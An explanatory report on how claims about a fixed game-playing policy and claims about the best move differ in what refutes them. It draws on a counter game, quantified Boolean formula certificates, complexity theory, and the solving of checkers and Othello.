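# Claims about a fixed AI policy and claims about the best move: how each is refuted, and which kind AI approval involves

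## Two claims about a game, and what it takes to refute each

A claim about good play can concern the player or the position. "This program never loses at checkers" is a policy claim, which covers one fixed program and everything that program may face. "This move wins" is a position claim, which covers the situation on the board, whoever plays on from there. Both are claims about all possible opposition, but different evidence refutes them. A single recorded loss refutes the claim about the program, but a recorded loss after the move doesn't refute the claim about the move, because a later blunder may have lost the game. This difference has a long history in logic, game theory and computer science. It matters for artificial intelligence because people who approve an AI system, or a plan that an AI system proposes, rely on claims of one kind or the other. A game with ten counters illustrates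 the difference.

### The game

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, open with the same game played with 21 chips.

A *position* is everything about the state of play that affects what can happen next, which here means the number of counters left and whose turn it is. Ferguson works backwards from the end to find which positions are good. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses against a competent opponent. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave four and win. Eight is a losing position too, because every move leaves five, six or seven.

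| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins |
| Winning move | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 1 | 2 |

The *game value* is the result when both sides play perfectly. From ten counters, it is a win for the first player, whose only winning first move is to take 2.

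A *policy* is a rule or program that picks an action in every situation it can encounter. In his textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which return one action for each state, from stochastic ones, which return probabilities. A policy is *fixed* if it does not change while someone is judging it. Game theorists would call a policy a *strategy*, but here that word is kept for a plan that someone offers as evidence and that gives one player an answer to everything the other might do.

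### Refuting the claim about the program

Consider a program that takes 1 each time, except that it takes everything when three or fewer counters remain. Its author claims that it never loses going first. An opponent replies with 1, then 3, then 3, and the number of counters on the table runs

10, 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 0.

The program took one counter from ten, one from eight and one from four, and the opponent took the last three. The claim is false. Anyone who doubts the record can start the program again, feed it the same three replies and watch it lose again, which is a *replay*. The three replies are an *exploit*, a sequence of moves that makes this particular policy fail. They are also a *witness*, meaning a piece of evidence that settles a claim once somebody has checked it. A witness counts as short if its length and the time needed to check it grow only moderately with the size of the problem.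 (Replay works this simply because the program is deterministic. A program that tosses coins may win the second time.)

Exactly 23 different games are possible against this program when it goes first from ten, and the opponent wins four of them. In one of the four, which runs 10, 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 0, the opponent wins despite playing badly. It takes 2 from nine and leaves seven, from which a good player would take 3 and win, but this program takes 1. An exploit can therefore include bad moves as long as it beats the policy in question, and anyone can see that it did without knowing the theory of the game. The loss also doesn't show that the starting position was bad, because the program's side had a winning position at ten and gave it up by taking 1.

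Confirming a policy claim takes more work. The same program never loses when it goes first from five counters, because it takes one, leaving four, and then takes whatever the opponent leaves. Confirming this requires checking all three of the opponent's possible replies, or finding an argument that covers them together, since a single won game shows what happens after only one of them.

### Confirming and refuting the claim about the move

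"Taking 2 from ten wins" is a position claim, and a true one. Confirming it means having an answer to every reply. The second player faces eight counters and may take 1, 2 or 3; the first player answers with 3, 2 or 1, so that four remain. The second player again has three choices, and the first player takes the rest. That makes nine lines, a *line* being one complete course of play:

| Second player's reply at eight | then takes 1 from four | then takes 2 from four | then takes 3 from four |
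|---|---|---|---|
| takes 1 | 10, 8, 7, 4, 3, 0 | 10, 8, 7, 4, 2, 0 | 10, 8, 7, 4, 1, 0 |
| takes 2 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 1, 0 |
| takes 3 | 10, 8, 5, 4, 3, 0 | 10, 8, 5, 4, 2, 0 | 10, 8, 5, 4, 1, 0 |

Two players can finish the game from eight counters in 81 different ways, but only nine of these lines need examining. This is because the first player needs just one good answer to each reply, so the other answers can be ignored. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, uses the term "solution tree" for a structure that includes every option at one player's turns and a single option at the other's.

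The claim "taking 1 from ten wins" is false, but losing a game after making that move is not enough to refute it. The program lost such a game, 10, 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 0. In another game, 10, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 0, the first player took 2, the one winning move, and still lost, because at seven counters the same player took 1 where 3 would have won. If a lost game were enough to refute a first move, this game would refute a correct one. Winning a game doesn't confirm the first move either. In 10, 9, 6, 4, 3, 0, the first player took 1, which was a mistake, and won because the second player replied with 3 instead of 1.

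Anyone who defends "taking 1 wins" can explain away a lost game by saying that the first player should have played differently afterwards. Refuting the claim therefore takes a strategy for the second player that wins however the first player continues. The second player takes 1 from nine, leaving eight, and then answers 1 with 3, 2 with 2, and 3 with 1. The first player has three choices at eight and three at four, which again makes nine lines, and the second player wins all nine. Refuting the false position claim takes the same kind of strategy and the same number of lines as confirming the true one.

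### The two claims in symbols

The policy claim is that, for every sequence of moves by the opponent, the program does not lose. The position claim is that, for every reply, there is an answer such that, for every further reply, there is an answer that takes the last counter. The letter π stands for the program, y₁, y₂ and so on for the opponent's moves, and x₁ and x₂ for the answers of the player who made the move under discussion. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and each x and y is 1, 2 or 3.

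Policy claim: ∀y₁ ∀y₂ … ∀yₖ : π does not lose to y₁, y₂, …, yₖ

Position claim ("taking 2 wins"): ∀y₁ ∃x₁ ∀y₂ ∃x₂ : 2 + y₁ + x₁ + y₂ + x₂ = 10

The program's own moves need no quantifier in the policy claim, because π determines them once the opponent's moves are known. In the position claim, the first player's later moves are not fixed, so each one needs its own "there is". This switching between "for every" and "there is" is called *quantifier alternation*. In *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, Demaine and Hearn give it as the reason many two-player games are hard to solve.

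To deny a statement of this form, one swaps every ∀ for ∃ and every ∃ for ∀, and denies what stands after the colon. Doing this to the policy claim leaves a row of "there is" signs and nothing else:

∃y₁ ∃y₂ … ∃yₖ : π loses to y₁, y₂, …, yₖ

One list of moves makes that true. The denial of a position claim still alternates. For "taking 1 wins", the second player's refutation establishes

∃y₁ ∀x₁ ∃y₂ ∀x₂ ∃y₃ : 1 + y₁ + x₁ + y₂ + x₂ + y₃ = 10

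and a list of five numbers cannot show this, because y₂ has to depend on x₁, and y₃ on x₂.

### How the gap grows

With ten counters, the difference between one line and nine is small. Suppose instead that a game offers three options at every turn and lasts 40 turns, 20 for each player. A game that refutes a policy claim has 40 moves, and the program supplies half of them. The full tree of possible play has 3⁴⁰ lines, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A strategy for one side includes only one move at each of that side's turns, but it still has 3²⁰ lines, about 3.5 billion. If the game is twice as long, the refuting line grows to 80 moves, while the strategy grows to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ lines.

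This gap applies only to refutation. Confirming by brute force that a program never loses also requires running it against some 3.5 billion sequences of opposing moves.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, has names for these kinds of claim. NP contains the claims that have a short, quickly checked witness whenever they are true, and coNP contains those that have a short, quickly checked refutation whenever they are false. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "This program never loses" is in coNP, provided that the program runs quickly and its games are of moderate length. Position claims for games of moderate length are in PSPACE because a computer can search the game tree one line at a time and erase each line when it is done, which takes little memory but a lot of time.

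*Lecture 22*, from an MIT course, offers a way to remember this by counting players. Short zero-player games, which run to their end without any choices, correspond to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. One-player games correspond to NP and two-player games to PSPACE. A replay has no players because every move is already recorded. The search for an exploit has one player because the program follows a fixed policy, while judging a move involves two.

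The one-player game can still be hard to win, because finding an exploit may mean searching all 3.5 billion sequences, even though checking one is quick. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with access to the data can check a proposed list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group. Whether a fast way must exist is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Fortnow expects the answer to be no, and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that NP and coNP differ would settle the problem, so that difference is also unproved, as is the difference between NP and PSPACE. It is therefore a well-supported conjecture, not a proven result, that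 position claims in general lack short witnesses.

It is also a conjecture about games that can grow, because the classes describe what happens as boards get bigger. *Lecture 22* uses chess as an example. Deciding who wins on the ordinary board takes a constant amount of time, though the constant is very large.

### When a pattern does the work

Some games avoid the explosion, and the counter game is one of them. The lost positions in the table are four and eight, and the winning rule is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. The proof has two steps. From a multiple of four, no move reaches another multiple of four, because a move removes only 1, 2 or 3 counters. From any other number, some move reaches a multiple of four. A player who once leaves a multiple of four can therefore do so at every later turn, until they take the last counter and leave zero. With ten million and two counters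 on the table, no computer could write out the strategy line by line, but the same two-step proof shows that taking 2 wins.

Ferguson shows that the pattern can be less obvious. If players may take 1, 3 or 4, the player to move loses against good play when the number left has remainder 0 or 2 on division by 7, so whoever starts from 100 loses. In Nim, where players take any number of counters from one of several heaps, the rule is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Demaine and Hearn note that this makes perfect play in Nim quick to compute. Some games that look much like Nim have no known rule of this sort.

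A program that plays a game may not have learned a pattern that people can state in a sentence. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained programs on Nim in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The programs became proficient only on boards with fewer than ten heaps. Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery, which correspond to the two kinds of claim. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, so calling a program a champion is a policy claim. An "expert" finds the best move in every position that can arise, so calling a program an expert makes a whole family of position claims. Their example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The correct first move leaves an even number of single counters. Every later move removes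 exactly one counter, so no later choice affects the result. A program can therefore be champion of that board by memorising the opening move, without learning anything about odd and even numbers.

A short proof can even establish that a position is won without identifying a winning move. In Chomp, players take turns biting squares from a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes the chosen square and everything above it and to the right, and whoever eats the poisoned bottom-left square loses. Suppose the first player bites off only the top-right corner. If that bite doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply. But any bite from the full bar also removes the top-right corner, so the first player could have opened with that reply instead. Either way, the first player has a winning opening move on every rectangular bar larger than one square.

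## A logical formula and a solver's strategy for it

The position claim about the counter game repeated one pattern, "for every reply there is an answer". Logicians study that pattern on its own, without counters or a board. A *quantified Boolean formula*, or QBF, is a statement about variables that take the value 0 (false) or 1 (true), with a "for every" or a "there is" in front of each variable. Here is one with four variables:

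∀y₁ ∃x₁ ∀y₂ ∃x₂ : x₁ ≠ y₁, and x₂ = (y₁ and y₂)

The expression "y₁ and y₂" has the value 1 if both variables are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Every such formula is also a game, as Heule, Seidl and Biere explain in *Efficient Extraction of Skolem Functions from QRAT Proofs*. One player sets the "for every" variables and tries to make the condition after the colon false, while the other sets the "there is" variables and tries to make it true. They move in the order in which the variables appear, and the formula is true exactly when the "there is" player can always win. "This formula is true" is therefore a position claim. The example is true because the "there is" player can win by setting x₁ to the opposite of y₁ and then, once y₂ is set, setting x₂ to 1 only if y₁ and y₂ are both 1.

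### A policy with one fault

Programs that decide such formulas are called QBF solvers. When a formula is true, many of them can also output *Skolem functions*, one for each "there is" variable. Each function computes its variable's value from the "for every" variables that come earlier. Together, the functions are a policy for the "there is" player, since they fix an answer to everything the opponent can do. In the example, the only correct functions are x₁ = not y₁ and x₂ = (y₁ and y₂).

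Suppose a faulty solver outputs x₁ = not y₁ and x₂ = y₂ instead. Substituting these into the condition removes the x variables. The first half becomes "not y₁ differs from y₁", which always holds. The second half becomes y₂ = (y₁ and y₂), which depends on the opponent's choices:

| y₁ | y₂ | x₂ under the faulty policy | x₂ needed | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wins |
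| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | loses |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wins |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | wins |

The assignment y₁ = 0, y₂ = 1 is an exploit. These two bits refute the claim that this policy never loses, and anyone can check them by hand. The formula is still true, because a different policy wins all four games.

The formula becomes false if the order of play changes so that the "there is" player has to set x₂ before seeing y₂. It then reads ∀y₁ ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂, with the same condition. The "for every" player wins by setting y₁ to 1 and y₂ to the opposite of x₂, because the condition would then hold only if x₂ equaled its own opposite. These two rules are *Herbrand functions*, the "for every" player's counterpart of Skolem functions. They refute the position claim because they beat every choice of x₁ and x₂.

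### Checking the policy and deciding the formula

Heule and colleagues check a set of Skolem functions in two steps. They first confirm that no function uses a variable that the opponent sets later. The function x₂ = (y₁ and y₂) passes this test in the original formula but fails it in the reordered one. They then make the substitution above and call a SAT solver once. A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make an ordinary formula true, and here it searches for values of the y variables that make the condition fail. Any values it finds are an exploit, and if none exist, the policy never loses.

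Fazekas, Heule and colleagues class this check as coNP-complete in *Skolem Function Continuation for Quantified Boolean Formulas*. Deciding whether the formula is true is PSPACE-complete. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Checking Herbrand functions is also in coNP. Under Balabanov and Jiang's definition in *Unified QBF Certification and its Applications*, Herbrand functions are correct if no values of the remaining variables satisfy the condition after substitution, so one satisfying assignment refutes them.

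Some solvers use the easier check as part of their search for an answer. They propose Skolem functions, look for an assignment that defeats them, repair the functions and try again. In the example, such a solver might propose x₂ = y₂, find that y₁ = 0, y₂ = 1 defeats it, and change the function to return 0 for that assignment. The solver stops when no assignment defeats its functions or when it has proved the formula false.

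### Certificates in practice

A correct set of Skolem functions is a policy that never loses. It also proves the formula true, so solver developers call it a *certificate*. Certificates can be large. Heule and colleagues extracted them for 32 true formulas from a 2012 solver evaluation, all of which the program Bloqqer could solve. The files ranged from 37 kilobytes to 14.8 megabytes. Two older tools produced certificates averaging 109 and 409 megabytes on the formulas they managed to solve.

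All 32 certificates passed, but checking took 47 seconds on average, compared with about one second for solving. One formula took 1.8 seconds to solve and 364 seconds to check. A coNP-complete check can be slow when no exploit exists, because the SAT solver has to rule out every assignment.

Fazekas and colleagues ran a larger test on 367 formulas that at least one solver had reported true in a 2016 evaluation. They allowed 15 minutes and 7 gigabytes of memory for the whole process. Their best combination of programs solved 282 formulas, extracted functions for 275 and confirmed the functions for 258, about 70% of the total. The checker never found a wrong function, and all the missing confirmations were due to running out of time or memory. An earlier trial in *The QBF Gallery* (2015) had succeeded on about two thirds of its formulas.

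For some formulas, every certificate is large. *Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE* (2026) analyses the core method of one widely used solver and shows how to extract a winning strategy from each of its proofs. If every winning strategy for a formula needs a great many different answers, the solver's proof must also be long.

Certificates matter most when solvers disagree. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) reports the latest evaluation, which included formulas that encode the game Connect Four. On one formula about an unfinished game, 13 solver configurations returned "true" and six returned "false". The organisers had one solver, DepQBF, write out a proof of its answer, confirmed that the formula was true, and disqualified the six configurations that had returned "false". Five of the six were versions of a single solver, whose developers later said that the errors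 occurred only with one build of the component HQSPre. The majority was right, but counting votes would have been a poor method because programs that share code can share a mistake. The proof also contains a way to play, and Balabanov and Jiang show how to extract it from proofs of this kind, as Skolem functions, in time proportional to the length of the proof.

Deciding the formulas is still hard for current programs. The winning solver in the main track settled 154 of 306 within 15 minutes each.

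In *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a protocol that lets one party convince a checker that it holds a winning strategy without revealing the strategy. Of the strategies they could obtain, the protocol verified 82% within 100 seconds.

### Two free players, one, or none

The formula and the faulty policy fit a scheme that covers games in general. Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, sort games by how many players still have choices to make and by whether the number of moves has a moderate limit. Leaving out their column for teams with hidden information, the scheme looks like this:

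| | Two free players | One free player | No free player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this position won? | Does this policy have an exploit? | Does this recorded game end in a loss? |
| Moderate length | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | in P |
| Unbounded length | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The questions in the first row restate the categories in this report's terms, with the same number of players as in *Lecture 22*. The question in the middle column is whether an exploit exists. The policy claim is that none exists, so it belongs to coNP rather than NP.

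EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with their size. Judging positions in chess, checkers and Go (under Japanese rules), extended to boards of any size, is complete for EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so no algorithm can judge all these positions in polynomial time. They have only conjectured that NP and PSPACE are also larger than P.

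In the unbounded row, the policy claim loses its advantage because an exploit may have exponentially many moves, so replaying it can take as long as the search. For example, a program might play well while a 60-bit counter runs and blunder when the counter overflows. The program is short, but the losing game lasts about 10¹⁸ moves, and replaying it at a billion moves per second would take more than 36 years.

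A policy claim therefore has a short refutation only under certain conditions:

- The policy is fixed. If a solver replaces x₂ = y₂ with a better function, the old exploit still refutes the old policy but may not touch the new one.
- The policy uses no randomness, or the record includes its random choices, so that a replay can repeat them. (Poker programs, which randomise on purpose, need a different treatment.)
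- Each move takes a feasible time to compute. *The Complexity of Deciding Characteristic Formulae Modulo Nested Simulation (extended abstract)* (2025) describes games in which players have to solve PSPACE problems in every round, and even a brief game of that sort could be slow to replay.
- The game has a moderate length.
- Anyone can recognise a loss at the end. With a formula this only takes putting in the values, whereas some failures outside games are much harder to identify.

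The faulty Skolem functions meet all five.

### Whether some short program never loses

A third claim lies between the two. It is that *some* short program never loses:

∃π ∀y₁ … ∀yₖ : π does not lose to y₁, …, yₖ

Here π ranges over all programs up to some moderate length. Confirming the claim means naming a program and confirming the policy claim about it. An exploit eliminates only one program, so a single exploit doesn't refute the claim. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and each one that encodes a program needs its own exploit unless an argument covers them together. Even a successful refutation wouldn't show that the position is lost, because a strategy too irregular for any short program to express might still win it.

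The claim switches once, from "there is" to "for every". Complexity theorists sort claims into the levels of the *polynomial hierarchy* by how many times they switch. Claims with no switches form the first level, which consists of NP and coNP, and claims with one switch form the second. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, where the number of switches has no fixed limit.

The claim is easier to check when every position of the game can be listed, because a computer can then check a strategy quickly by going through the list. Ehlers (2011) surveys this case in *Small witnesses, accepting lassos and winning strategies in ω-automata and games*. For games in which one player only has to avoid losing, finding the smallest winning strategy is NP-complete. Games such as chess have far too many positions to list.

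If every winnable game of moderate length had a short perfect policy, the claim that a position is won would be equivalent to the claim that some short program wins from it. The long alternation of "there is a move" and "for every reply" would shrink to a single switch, from "there is a program" to "for every sequence of replies". All of PSPACE would then collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

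The *Karp–Lipton theorem* (1980) reaches a similar conclusion from a much weaker assumption. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and each input size can have its own circuit. If circuits of moderate size can solve the problems in NP, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. *Separating Circuits* (2021) sets out the main step, which starts from a claim of the form "for every u there is a v such that φ(u, v)", where φ is easy to check. Finding v is a problem of the NP kind, and a circuit that can tell whether a solution exists can also be used to find one, by settling the bits of v one at a time. So if such circuits of moderate size exist, some circuit C returns a suitable v for every u, and the claim becomes "there is a C such that for every u, φ(u, C(u))". This reverses the order of the quantifiers, and C is in effect a short policy that answers every u. Repeating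 the step removes the extra quantifier alternations from longer claims.

In *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?*, Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) use the theorem to show why Skolem functions must sometimes be large. Their formula takes a network of acquaintances and a number k as input and asks for k people who all know one another, as in Fortnow's Facebook example. A Skolem function for this formula finds such a group whenever one exists. If the function were always moderate in size, NP problems would have moderate-sized circuits and the hierarchy would collapse.

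Adding one move to their formula turns it into a game that the second player can always win. The first player draws a network of acquaintances. The second player then either names k people who all know each other or says that no such group exists. In the second case, the first player wins only by naming such a group. Every network has a correct reply, so the position claim is true, and the proof takes a few lines. But a perfect policy must determine for every network whether such a group exists. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial in the size of the network bounds the size of such policies.

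Later work has made the assumption look even less plausible by showing that more would follow from it. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (2025) recounts one argument that, if moderate-sized circuits for NP problems existed, a judge with limited time could settle any claim in the hierarchy by hearing two rivals, one defending "yes" and the other "no", who each hand over a circuit. In November 2026, Hirsch and Volkovich proved in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* that the hierarchy would collapse to a class contained in both of the smallest classes to which it was previously known to collapse. That class is also contained in a third, for which they proved the collapse in the same paper.

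Nobody has proved that the circuits don't exist. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) shows that every Boolean formula has Skolem functions of moderate size if and only if NP problems have circuits of moderate size, so a proof that some Skolem functions must be large would settle a famous open question. The theorem also concerns the worst case. The first stage of Akshay and colleagues' method produces only functions of moderate size, and in their experiments it was enough for a large majority of the public test problems. *The Limitations and Power of NP-Oracle-Based Functional Synthesis Techniques* (2025) shows that an algorithm can very probably find a suitable function with a moderate number of calls to a SAT solver when the condition forces a variable's value, as it does for x₁ and x₂ in the example, and a small circuit computes that value.

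## Checkers and Othello: proving a position and obtaining a program that never loses

Board games have much larger counterparts to the strategies that formula solvers write out as evidence. In April 2007, the University of Alberta (2007) announced that checkers is a draw when neither player makes a mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues there had been working on the problem since 1989, with one long break. Checkers pieces move diagonally forward, and a player who can capture must do so. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to list.

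"Checkers is a draw" combines two position claims. Black, who moves first, can avoid losing, and so can White. The proof required a strategy for each side with a reply to every move the opponent might make.

### Searching from both ends

The team began at the end of the game, much as Ferguson did with the counters. They worked out the value of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how their program went through the positions repeatedly, marking those it could show to be wins or losses. When a pass changed nothing, the undecided positions had to be draws. The *endgame databases* give the result of 3.9 × 10¹³ positions and take up 237 gigabytes.

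A second search ran forward from the opening. A program called the proof-tree manager stored the tree of moves, picked out positions whose values would advance the proof, and sent them to other programs called proof solvers. A solver first ran Chinook, the team's champion checkers program, for about 15 seconds. If Chinook found no definite result, a program designed for proving results had another 100 seconds. On average, about 50 computers did this work.

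Chinook's scores are estimates, and the manager used them only to postpone work. According to *Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, the manager first treated a position as won if its score showed a large enough advantage. Each time the proof was complete on that assumption, the threshold rose and the manager completed the proof again, until the proof no longer relied on any estimate. The stored tree has about 10⁷ positions, and each stands for a search of about 10⁷ more. The forward search therefore covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million that exist. The search could be this small because a strategy needs only one good answer to each opposing move.

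### The opening 09-13

Checkers players number the 32 squares in use, so 09-13 is a move from square 9 to square 13. If Black opens with it, White has seven replies:

| White's reply | Black's answer | Stored positions left after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 22-17 | 13-22 (forced) | 275,097 |
| 21-17 | 05-09 | 684,403 |
| 22-18 | 10-15 | 265,745 |
| 23-18 | 05-09 | 274,376 |
| 23-19 | 11-16 | 358,544 |
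| 24-19 | 11-15 | 212,217 |
| 24-20 | 11-15 | 339,562 |

If White answers 09-13 with 22-17, Black has to capture, and the solvers proved that the resulting position is a draw. The move 09-13 therefore cannot win for Black, and this one reply is enough to establish that upper bound.

The lower bound takes more work because White might have a better reply than 22-17. The team also had to examine the other six replies, and for each they found an answer that gives Black at least a draw. Together, the two bounds prove that 09-13 is a draw.

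This shows that Black can avoid losing from the starting position. To show that Black can't force a win, the team also had to find one reply for White to each of Black's six other first moves that avoids a loss. For five of the six, White has a reply that forces Black to capture, so each added only one three-move opening. Against the sixth, 12-16, the team chose the reply 24-19, after which Black has seven continuations. The reply 23-19 would have required only one opening, but human analysts thought that line was winning for Black, and the team's early analysis agreed. The total was 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings, out of roughly 300.

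### What a lost game would refute

The proof gives both the value of the starting position and a way to play. A program can follow the stored tree, run a solver when the stored line ends, and continue until it reaches the databases. The solver is needed because storing every line in full would have taken tens of terabytes. The team's policy claim is that this program gets at least a draw against any opponent, with either color.

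As with the counter program, one recorded loss would refute this claim but would not settle whether checkers is a draw. A replay would help locate the fault, which might be a wrong value in the proof or a bug in the code that reads the proof during play.

Somebody can also prove a position's value without finding a strategy that achieves it. Schaeffer and colleagues use three degrees of solving, which Victor Allis defined in 1994. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if the value of its starting position is known. It is *weakly solved* if there is also a strategy that achieves this value from the start with reasonable computing resources. It is *strongly solved* if there is such a strategy for every position. Without the condition on resources, chess would count as solved, since a simple program could search the whole game given unlimited time.

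Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) bases the proof that the first player can win on two lemmas: an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it, and the game cannot end in a draw. As in Chomp, if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use it, by placing a stone anywhere and then playing as if moving second. If the strategy called for a cell the first player already held, the first player could play in any empty cell instead. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and since draws are impossible, the first player must have one.

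The argument proves that the first player has a winning strategy on the 11 × 11 board but does not identify it, so there is no program to test. A first player who loses has made a mistake somewhere, but the proof does not help find it.

The definition of "weakly solved" varies, however. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), a paper on a small version of the single-player puzzle 2048, calls a game weakly solved when the value of its starting position is known. By that definition, Hex would count as weakly solved even if no one knew a winning strategy.

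### Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs, which then change color, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The game has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play.

Othello starts with 60 empty squares, and Takizawa divided the game at the points where 50 and 36 remain. There are 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move, counting rotations and mirror images of a position as the same position. Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each one. He then selected 2,587 of them and predicted their results, so that if every prediction was right, the starting position had to be a draw.

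Proving the predictions required searching further, to positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax could solve exactly. An algorithm listed the positions that would prove a prediction if their estimated values were correct. When Edax found a different value, the algorithm used the correct one and listed further positions. It stopped when none remained to be solved. Edax solved 1,505,367,525 positions and searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ to do so, about 15,000 times as many as the forward search in checkers. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

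In *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (roughly, "Let's settle in black and white whether Othello has been solved"), Yamana (2024) explains that a weak solution needs much less work than a strong one because some positions need only a proof that one side gets at least a draw, and most need no proof at all. Strong players had long expected the result.

Much of the computing went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Edax's estimates may have been systematically wrong for positions that rarely arise in real games, and Takizawa concluded that no estimated lead was large enough to justify skipping a position. The checkers team also spent most of their search effort turning likely wins into proven ones, since a losing side can delay the end by making one terrible move after another.

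Takizawa also wrote a program that plays from the results. It looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search to the end of the game. The program is guaranteed never to lose, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Edax takes a long time to search some of the later positions, and Takizawa describes the work as "just above the criteria for weakly solving" the game.

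### Never losing and always playing the best move

A program can achieve the value of the starting position and still play badly, as the counter game shows. Suppose the program always removes 1 unless it can take everything, and it moves first from eight counters. Eight is a lost position, so the program achieves its value whatever the result. In the game 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 0, the opponent blunders by taking 1 from seven. The program could then win by taking 2, but it takes 1 and loses. A program that draws from a drawn position can also miss a win this way.

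A program with a database of correct values can still fail to win a won position. The checkers databases record whether a position is won, but not how far away the win is. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that Chinook could reach a won ten-piece position and then move from one won position to another forever. They had not seen this happen, but it would turn a win into a draw.

*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) defines a degree of solving between weak and strong. One player always makes the best move, with a rule to break ties, while the other may play anything. A *semi-strong solution* gives the exact value of every position that can arise this way, whichever player is the perfect one, and the best move on the perfect player's turns. The program can therefore find the best reply however many times its opponent has blundered. The solution does not cover positions that arise only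 when both players make mistakes.

Fixing one player's moves leaves only one player free to choose, as when the counter program played an opponent. Takizawa calls the result a *derived game* and proves that its positions have the same values as in the original game, because the fixed moves are best moves. If the fixed policy made mistakes, the values in the derived game would reflect how well that policy does rather than how good each position is.

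In an idealized game with b options at every turn and d turns, a weak solution takes about b^(d/2) positions if the search always tries the best move first. A semi-strong solution takes at most about d times as many, while listing the full game tree takes about b^d. Takizawa also counted positions in two real games:

| | Weak | Semi-strong | Part kept for playing | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello on a 6 × 6 board | 1.3 billion | 43 billion | 97 million | more than 4.4 trillion |
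| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 342 million | 4.5 trillion |

The strong count for 6 × 6 Othello is incomplete because the computer ran out of storage when it reached positions with 25 discs on the board. For Connect Four, Takizawa used an existing strong solution to put the moves in the best order, so those figures show how large a solution can be under ideal conditions, but not how much computation it would take to find one from scratch. In 6 × 6 Othello, only 0.23% of the positions in the semi-strong total are needed for playing, and the rest are included so that others can verify the answers.

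### How errors would come to light

Playing against these programs would expose only some errors in their data. An opponent can win by steering the game to a position that the data overrate for the program's side. But if the data underrate a good position, the program avoids it and still never loses.

None of the team's own checks detected the worst known error in the checkers project. In October 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently calculated the databases up to eight pieces, and a comparison showed that a few thousand of Chinook's seven-piece values were wrong. The team's checks tested whether each value agreed with the values of the positions it led to. Wrong values can pass such a test if they are consistent with one another. For instance, if two positions lead only to each other, the true result is a draw by repetition, but the test would also pass if both were labeled "win for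 White".

After that, Schaeffer and colleagues added checksums to every block of data. They also dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash, and at least once a month a file failed to copy correctly. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program Kingsrow, confirmed the whole nine-piece database and had checked 30% of the ten-piece one when *Solving Checkers* appeared. Gilbert's own database, which he discussed in an interview with The Checker Maven, gives the exact value of every position with up to ten pieces and no more than five a side.

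In August 2004, the team thought they had finished the proof for their first opening, but an inspection showed that the forward search had left out some positions in which one side was seven or more pieces ahead. The results for these positions seemed obvious, but the proof was incomplete without them, and the team took until January 2005 to add them.

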